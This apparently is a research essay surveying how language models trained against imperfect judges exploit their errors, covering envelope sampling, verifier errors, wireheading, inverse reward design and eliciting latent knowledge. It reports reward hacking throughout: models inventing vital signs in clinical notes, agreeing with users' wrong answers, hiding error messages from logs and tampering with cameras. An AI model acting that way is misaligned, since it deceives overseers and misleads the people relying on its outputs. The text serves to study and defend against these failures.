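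Like the bound of Hsu and colleagues, this one allows a small error in the sample to become a large loss after training. But here the developer can choose the sample, and can reduce C by using more of the labels on outputs that training could make common.

The developer doesn't know h in advance, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both h and r are reasonably close to the original score. They set a limit S on how much the correction can differ between any two outputs, and a limit M on the standard deviation of the corrections. For each output, they then take the highest probability it could have under a model trained on any score within these limits. Drawing outputs in proportion to these maximum probabilities, which they call envelope sampling, gives the smallest possible worst-case value of C.

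The rule has an explicit formula. If p is the probability of an output under a model trained on the original judge, the chance of selecting it for labelling is proportional to

p / (p + (1 − p) exp(−D/β))

where D is the smaller of S and M/√(p(1 − p)). In practice, the developer trains a model against the original judge, draws outputs from it, and discards the common ones more often than the rare ones. The sample therefore covers outputs that the judge already overrates and others that could become likely after a modest correction. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually cannot verify whether the true reward lies within the limits.

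### One good output and many bad ones

An example shows how many labels this can save. Suppose a prompt has one good output, with a true reward of 0, and K bad ones, each with a true reward of −1. The judge gives the good output a score of 0 and mistakenly gives every bad one a positive score. The base model assigns the bad outputs equal probabilities that sum to ε. Each label corrects the score of only one output.

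Suppose K is 100, ε is 0.01 and the judge gives each bad output a score of 1. At β = 0.1, missing a single bad output is enough to cause serious harm. Its base probability is 0.0001, but training multiplies this by exp(10), or about 22,000, and after normalization the trained model produces it about 69% of the time.

Finding all 100 bad outputs by sampling from the base model takes about 52,000 labels on average. Sampling from the envelope takes about 520 if it gives all 101 outputs roughly equal probability. In general, sampling from the base model requires on the order of (K/ε) log K labels, and envelope sampling requires on the order of K log K. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other way of drawing independent samples can improve on K log K by more than a constant factor.

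The assumption that each label corrects only one output is pessimistic. A real reward model or a written set of grading rules can generalize from one corrected mistake to similar ones, so a few well-chosen labels may be enough.

### Invented vital signs and agreeable answers

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on clinical notes. A small Qwen model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations, and a larger one scored them for completeness. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. A model trained on the completeness score nevertheless recorded a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other measurements, and the judge gave the note full marks.

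The researchers selected eight notes for review, drawing them either from the base model or by envelope sampling. GPT-5.6 Terra assessed the notes in place of a physician, and GPT-5.6 Sol used the assessments to rewrite the judge's grading instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writing model against each revised judge, in three separate runs.

| | Before training | Labels on base-model notes | Labels from envelope sampling |
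|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness according to the original judge | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Labelling base-model notes did little to fix the judge. After half as much training, one run with the original instructions produced 15 notes out of 64 with three or more invented vital signs. Eight labels on base-model notes reduced this only to 13, while eight labels from envelope sampling reduced it to zero. Envelope sampling mainly prevented damage and did not clearly make the notes better than before training, since the increase in quality from 0.651 to 0.658 is well within the margin of error.

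In the other experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered factual questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Only the correct answer and the user's answer were available, so the researchers could calculate the exponential tilt exactly, without training a model. They instructed the judge to reward agreement with the user. Before tilting, the model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting it towards the judge's scores at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%.

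After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% when the labelled answers came from envelope sampling and still above 33% when they came from the base model. The base model gave the correct answer 97% of the time, so labelling its answers mostly confirmed scores that did no harm. Envelope sampling drew the wrong answer half the time. It needed about 450 draws to cover all 116 answers to the 58 questions, compared with more than 14,000 for the base model.

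The method still needs enough labels for the amount of optimization. With only 64 labels and β reduced to 0.125, the error rate after envelope sampling was 47%, compared with 90% without labels. Because this experiment used the exact tilt, imperfect training cannot explain its results. They show that changing the likelihood can prevent the harm while the base model and β stay the same.

### Repeated rounds of labelling

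Developers commonly use iterated RLHF to find errors that appear during training. They collect new human judgments on the current model's outputs, retrain the reward model and continue training the language model. If the language model has started to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the new sample will contain many examples of it. Each round requires more labels and another training run, an expense that Dandapanthula and colleagues want to avoid.

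They also tested a single step of this process by labelling outputs from the model trained on the original judge without the envelope's reweighting. On clinical notes, this worked at least as well as envelope sampling. After 64 training updates, 1 of 192 notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 for envelope sampling and 29 for labels on base-model notes. Quality was 0.680, compared with 0.666 for envelope sampling, a difference within the margin of error, and 0.589 for labels on base-model notes.

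The clinical experiment is good evidence for labelling what the judge-trained model writes. But it is weak evidence for the envelope formula because the researchers set the sampler to keep about 80% of the notes it drew, which made its sample nearly the same as an ordinary one from the judge-trained model.

The reweighting made a bigger difference on the factual questions. After 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% with envelope sampling and 4.8% with labels on the judge-trained model's answers. Covering all 116 answers took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and 1,055 without the reweighting.

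Reweighting should matter most when the judge overrates some bad outputs much more than others. In one simulation, four bad outputs that were about equally common under the base model had scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. At β = 0.5, a model trained on these scores produces the first about 400 times as often as the second. Labeling its outputs would reveal the judge's error on the first, but the error on the second might show up only after another round of training. The judge can also underrate good outputs, and a model trained against it then stops producing them. Envelope sampling can uncover both kinds of error in one round.

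Envelope sampling requires a model already trained against the faulty judge, and it can discard nearly all of its samples. One simulation would have needed about 240,000 draws for every output it kept. Training a model to produce the desired sample directly worked in small simulations, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet demonstrated this at scale for language models.

Repeated labelling can also address mistakes that the repaired judge makes later, when training has led the language model to produce new kinds of output. But the protection may be brief. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, the model soon learned to exploit the score-only judge again after every update. Developers who rely on this method have to collect new labels before the model learns to exploit the latest version of the judge.

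Both methods assume the new labels are correct. In the experiment with factual questions, the researchers had checked the answers against primary sources. In the clinical experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra both provided the labels and evaluated the final notes, so any error in how it judged notes would have affected the labels and the evaluation. If the people labelling contract answers cannot search a case database, envelope sampling will efficiently find answers like B for them to review, but they may approve every one.

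## Whether any likelihood could refer to true desirability

New labels can repair a judge only if whoever supplies them can tell good outputs from bad ones. A developer who could do this for every output would not need the judge at all. The target would simply be the base model conditioned on G:

π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) P(G | x, y)

This formula is no harder to write than the exponential tilt, but using it requires a value of P(G | x, y) for every output the language model might write, including those nobody has read. Developers could try to obtain these values from the verdicts they already have, by working out how the judge errs and correcting for it.

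### Correcting verdicts for known error rates

An error model gives the probability of approval for good outputs and for bad ones, P(J | G, y) and P(J | not G, y). In the simplest version, the judge approves good outputs at a rate a and bad ones at a rate b. If a share g of some group of outputs is good, the judge's approval rate for the group is

q = a g + b (1 − g)

and therefore

g = (q − b) / (a − b)

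Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a is 0.80 and b is 0.10, a group with an approval rate of 45% is half good.

Measuring a and b requires a set of outputs whose quality is known by other means. The rates must also stay the same during training, but they change if persuasive outputs become more common. In the three-group example, using the error rates for the base model's outputs gives an estimate of 122% good outputs after twenty favourable verdicts, when the true share is 22%. That estimate is impossible, so it at least shows that the error model is wrong. But if persuasive outputs had initially been as common as good ones, and the judge had approved both 80% of the time, the estimate would have settled at 100%, a possible figure, while the true share was 50%.

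Several judges can replace the outside measurement if each does better than chance and their errors are independent once we know whether an output is good, but this is a strong assumption. With three such judges, the frequencies of their agreements and disagreements determine all six error rates and the share of good outputs. The same frequencies fit a second solution, in which "good" and "bad" are swapped and all three judges are usually wrong, so someone still has to assume that the judges are mostly right. The calculation also finds whatever the judges respond to in common, so if none of them can look up court cases, it may sort legal answers by how authoritative they sound.

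### Why verdicts alone cannot settle the question

The trusting hypothesis about a judge is that the outputs the judge tends to approve are good. The suspicious hypothesis is that those outputs are good except for the persuasive ones, such as answer B. The hypotheses differ on which outputs are good, but both give each output y the same probability of approval, p(y).

Let D be a record of n outputs and the verdicts on them. Some procedure chose the outputs, perhaps after looking at earlier verdicts, but without any other information about which outputs are good. Write c for the probability that it chose a particular output at its turn, and let v be 1 if the judge approved that output and 0 if not. Under either hypothesis, the probability of the whole record is a product over its n entries:

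P(D | hypothesis) = Π c p(y)^v (1 − p(y))^(1−v)

Nothing on the right depends on the hypothesis, so Bayes' rule gives

P(trusting | D) / P(suspicious | D) = P(trusting) / P(suspicious)

Someone who starts out 70% confident in the trusting hypothesis and 30% confident in the suspicious one is still 70% confident after a million verdicts. But if they search once for the court case in answer B and find nothing, and such searches are right 95% of the time, their confidence in the trusting hypothesis falls to 11%.

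The argument also applies to anything developers compute from the verdicts, such as a reward model or the disagreement within an ensemble. It still holds when p(y) is uncertain, as long as beliefs about p(y) are the same under both hypotheses.

Verdicts can still distinguish between hypotheses that predict different verdicts, and they can change someone's opinion of a particular output. The archaeologist is right to grow suspicious after twenty positive tests in a row, but that suspicion depends on already believing that some pots contain an added trace element. An archaeologist who had never considered this would take the same results as near-certain proof.

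In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove several versions of this result for training in which a program, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each answer. They assume the program accepts every correct answer and consider every way of dividing the accepted answers into correct and incorrect ones. The training record has the same distribution under all these divisions, even if it includes the model's weights and gradients. An alarm for accepted errors that relies on the record therefore goes off just as often when there are none. No adjustment to training based on the record can guarantee fewer errors without risking the loss of correct answers, because an adjustment that helps under one division does harm under the division that swaps the correct and incorrect answers.

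These limits apply to guarantees that hold for every division. The record contains the text of the answers, so somebody who understands the task may well recognize the wrong ones, in which case that understanding is the additional information.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but a program checked only the last two digits of its answers. Each prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of the answers but only 2.2% were correct, so its verdicts gave no sign of the collapse. As in the "python" experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the collapse came from the way training works and not from exact conditioning.

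Moya and colleagues then audited the accepted answers for full correctness and pushed the model away from the errors they found, adjusting each push so that it would not slow the rise in acceptance. Any loss of accepted errors then had to become a gain in correct answers. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Copying the hint was enough to pass, so the errors were probably similar, which would have made a partial audit more effective than it would be against varied mistakes.

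### Rewards as evidence about a hidden goal

Some researchers have tried to build the missing assumptions into the agent. The agent treats reward as evidence about what somebody wants, rather than as the goal.

In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to prevent wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. Their agent has a prior over utility functions u, each of which assigns a value u(s) to every state s. When the agent receives a reward r in state s, it keeps only the functions with u(s) = r, then chooses actions by their expected utility under those functions. But all of those functions assign s the value r, so the expected utility is also r. Without further constraints, the agent therefore values every action as an ordinary reward maximizer would.

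They illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that can lose or reach a neutral position. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function on which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one on which it is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 on both. If the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a reward of 1, that reward rules out the more likely function, so the agent values the loss at 1.

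Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent to take an action only if the rewards it predicts it will observe have the same distribution as the rewards it would expect from its beliefs about utility. Under this restriction, evidence leaves those beliefs unchanged on average, so the agent cannot gain by arranging favourable evidence. Losing on purpose is then worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

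The constraint removes the incentive to corrupt the signal, but the method assumes that the signal is accurate unless the agent corrupts it, which is false when the judge is honestly mistaken. The method also needs a prior over utility functions, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to specify one. They considered modelling how the observed reward depends on the true reward, in effect an error model, but feared that this would be too hard in most settings.

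Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, do use an error model, though for the person who designs a reward function and not for a judge of outputs. They assume that designers test a reward in a few situations and tend to choose one that leads to good behaviour there. The probability of the chosen reward, given the true one, is proportional to

exp(k × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in the test situations)

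where a larger k stands for a more skilful designer.

In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a robot's designer considers only grass and dirt and forgets about lava. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the evidence is equally likely under every penalty, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay at the prior. The identical likelihoods are useful here because they let the robot work out what it has no evidence about. If it plans for the worst plausible reward, it avoids the lava. In simulations, such robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, although both did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for familiar terrain.

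A robot this cautious would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. More fundamentally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the prior must include something close to the true reward and that their error model leaves out systematic bias. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also assumes a prior over true rewards.

The omission of bias matters in the contract example. A designer who rewards confident citations because the test answers looked right has seen answers like B and misjudged them, rather than overlooking something like lava. The method would therefore treat the reward as evidence that B is good.

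### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model the errors evaluators make when they see only part of what an agent did. An evaluator forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief, so ordinary RLHF favours behaviour that looks good. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking behaviour differs from the best, then compared with the best it must lead the evaluator to overestimate it more, sacrifice real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less, or both. An agent that installs software can do the first by hiding error messages from the log, and the second by filling the log with details that the evaluator would rather not read.

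Even if the developers know exactly how the evaluator forms beliefs and can collect unlimited comparisons, they may not be able to fully determine what is desirable. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether the agent left error messages on or switched them off. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the developers can learn only the average of their values from the feedback. Values of 5 for leaving the messages on and 5 for switching them off lead the evaluator to the same choices as 1 and 9, or −95 and 105. An agent trained on −95 and 105 would switch off error messages whenever it could.

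Other comparisons sometimes supply the missing information. The value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its steps, so a step whose value is unclear in one sequence may be easier to isolate in another. In the example with the detailed log, this is enough to determine all values up to a constant. Lang and colleagues prove that in such cases small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

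Researchers tested a version of RLHF that accounts for the evaluator's beliefs in four small simulations where they knew those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF led to the wrong action in all four. Accounting for the beliefs led to the right action in three, although the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck.

This is the most encouraging result for error models, but it assumes that the developers know the evaluator's beliefs and that values add up over steps, and no verdict could have established either assumption. A lawyer without a case database is a less favorable case, because approval of a confident answer reflects only an average over real and invented cases.

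### Telling mistakes from preferences

Christiano has argued that modelling people's mistakes is the hard part of inferring their goals, even with unlimited data. With a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it, a system could predict the person perfectly. But copying the table would only reproduce the person's behaviour. To do better than the person, the system would have to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano thinks that simple error models, such as rational choice with some random noise, are good enough for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

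Filan (2020) notes that people do not pursue their goals optimally and that nobody knows exactly how they fall short. The remark introduces an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah about learning people's goals and shortcomings together.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot fill this gap. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour with whatever skill or bias the person has. Any reward can explain any behaviour, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the reward. The likelihood of a reward is a sum over planners:

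P(behaviour | R) = Σ P(behaviour | R, p) P(p)

It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the prior over planners.

A preference for simple explanations is not enough to identify what a person values from their behaviour. Among the simplest explanations of any behaviour are that the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they did, that they always do the opposite of what they value, and that they have no preferences and just happen to behave that way. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a proof, that sensible explanations are more complex than these three degenerate ones, because they must specify many biases and the strength of each. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward in a sensible explanation gives another that is about equally simple.

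The same problem affects the two hypotheses about the judge. The suspicious hypothesis is longer than the trusting one because it must also describe which outputs are persuasive. If that description takes 20 bits, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit puts the odds against the suspicious hypothesis at about a million to one. More verdicts would not change those odds.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the task is hopeless. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A system that started with a few of these assumptions might infer the rest. For legal answers, one such assumption is that a lawyer who approves an invented case has made a mistake, rather than shown a preference for invented cases. It is easy to write down an assumption about citations, but much harder to cover every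 way a text can mislead.

### Evidence from outside the verdict

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* which other data would help. If nothing limits how observed rewards can differ from true ones, every possible world has a counterpart with the same observations and the opposite true rewards. An agent loses in one of these worlds whatever it gains in the other, so no strategy can reduce its worst-case loss below half of the largest possible loss.

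Limiting the number of errors is not enough. In one construction, at most two states report wrong rewards, and states with high true rewards are common. An agent that uses observed rewards only as evidence about true ones can still settle permanently in the worst state, because the state that looks best on the available evidence may be one with a wrong reward. With 100 states, the agent can miss 99% of the reward it could have had.

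The agent is vulnerable because it learns about each state only while it is there, so whatever inflates the reward also prevents a correction. The agent can learn the true rewards if it also gets information about each state from elsewhere. One source that it knows to be reliable is enough. Otherwise it needs more than twice as many sources as could be unreliable, so that the reliable ones form a majority. Careful human evaluation in a controlled setting could satisfy these conditions. Watching a supervisor's actions would often fail to, because those actions mostly carry information about nearby states.

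A verdict on a persuasive text has the same weakness, since the judge forms an opinion by reading the text that misleads them. A search of a case database, by contrast, gives the same result however convincing the answer is. Relying on other judges to outvote a mistaken one is less promising when they share the same mistakes. Everitt and colleagues say their conditions suit faulty sensors better than irrational supervisors or mistaken evaluations.

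The language model itself might be another source of evidence. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras. The predictor may contain information about the tampering, and the problem is how to extract it.

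A second model, a reporter, can be trained to answer questions about what is happening, using situations simple enough for people to check. A reporter that translates what the predictor represents would pass this training, but so would one that infers what a person would conclude from the pictures. Their answers differ only where the pictures mislead people, and the trainers have no correct answers for those cases.

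Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that even flawless training answers don't favor a model that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner believes. If the questioner is sometimes wrong, the training answers will contain mistakes, and the model that reports the questioner's beliefs will fit them better.

One suggested remedy was to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers and describes some situation consistent with the pictures. Its answers vary a lot without being any more truthful, and they may be easier to compute than an honest translation.

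A model that has made up a court case may well represent internally that it did so. If developers could reliably read that representation, they would have evidence about answer B that does not depend on the judge. To conclude that the method is reliable, they would have to test it on answers they can check, then assume it also works on answers they can't.

### Goodness as the verdict of a better judge

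The discussion so far has treated goodness as separate from any verdict, but an output may be good precisely when an idealized judge would approve it. Such a judge would have all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to think and protection from manipulation. If so, it would be right to condition on a verdict, but it should be the idealized judge's verdict instead of the actual judge's.

This is a serious reply because it gives the likelihood something to refer to. If J* is the idealized verdict, the target is π0(y|x) P(J* | x, y). But the reply does not make inference from ordinary verdicts valid. The proof about the trusting and suspicious hypotheses also works with J* in place of G, since actual judges would behave the same way whether or not the idealized judge agreed with them.

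The reply is more helpful as a guide to collecting data. Developers can give judges a case database, then more time, then an opposing expert, and record how the verdicts change. If lawyers' approval of answer B drops from 90% to 5% once they can search for the case, the drop is strong evidence about what an idealized judge would decide. Lang and colleagues similarly suggest combining a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. Going beyond the best available judges still requires assuming that further improvements would not reverse their verdicts.

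People can also disagree about which idealization is right. This hardly matters for an invented court case, since any well-informed judge would object to it. It matters more for advice on whether to leave a job, because a person who reflected on it for a year might reach different conclusions depending on whom they talked to and what they read first. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They describe reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's proposal that people revise their principles and judgments until the two fit together, as underdefined and disputed. For questions like whether to leave a job, there may be no single J* for a likelihood to describe.

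### Goals that a program can check

For some goals, a mechanical check replaces the judge's opinion. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Apart from bugs in the checker, its approval rate is 1 for valid proofs and 0 for invalid ones, however convincing they look. Conditioning on acceptance is then the same as conditioning on validity, and no amount of optimization can get an invalid proof accepted.

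The check does not show that the formal statement expresses what people wanted to prove. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, so a short valid proof may establish nothing of interest. Programs have the same problem. If a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. The developer must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. People must again judge whether a specification is complete in this sense, but a specification is usually much shorter than the outputs it governs, and they need to get it right only once.

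Many tasks are partly checkable. In the contract example, a database search could reject every answer that cites a nonexistent case. At β = 0.25, this would remove B, which had 90% of the probability, and leave the correct answer A with 99%. But suppose 1% of the base model's answers, replacing some off-topic ones, cite a real case that does not support their conclusion, and the judge scores them as highly as B. These answers would pass the search and receive 47% of the probability. Even when a check works perfectly, optimization can still favor errors that the check doesn't cover and the judge misses.

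### Mild optimization with an imperfect judge

Developers may not need an accurate likelihood if they don't optimize very hard. Everitt and colleagues study quantilization, in which an agent picks at random among all states with an observed reward above some threshold. Suppose the observed reward is wrong in at most 0.1% of states and the true rewards are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1. With a well-chosen threshold, the agent then loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward, even if the errors are in the worst possible places. An agent that always chose the state with the highest observed reward could lose nearly all of the maximum reward.

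The equivalent for a language model is to sample from the base model and accept only outputs in the top fraction f of the judge's scores. This makes no output more than 1/f times as likely as before. If a share ε of the base model's outputs is persuasive and bad, their share of the accepted outputs is at most ε/f. With ε at one in 10,000 and f at 1%, no more than 1% of the accepted outputs can be persuasive and bad, whatever errors the judge makes. Best-of-100 has the same limit, because drawing n outputs and keeping one can make an output at most n times as likely. The exponential tilt has no such fixed limit as β shrinks.

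This guarantee is the most practical of the replies because it needs no error model, but it is useless against common errors. If 10% of the base model's outputs were persuasive and bad, they could fill the entire top 1%. A developer therefore has to know that ε, the share of such outputs, is small. It cannot be estimated from the judge's verdicts alone, because it depends on which outputs are actually good. To be 95% confident that ε is below one in 10,000, someone would have to examine about 30,000 random outputs and find no persuasive bad ones. Envelope sampling could concentrate these checks on the outputs that training might make common, but it would still need a checker that can judge those outputs correctly.
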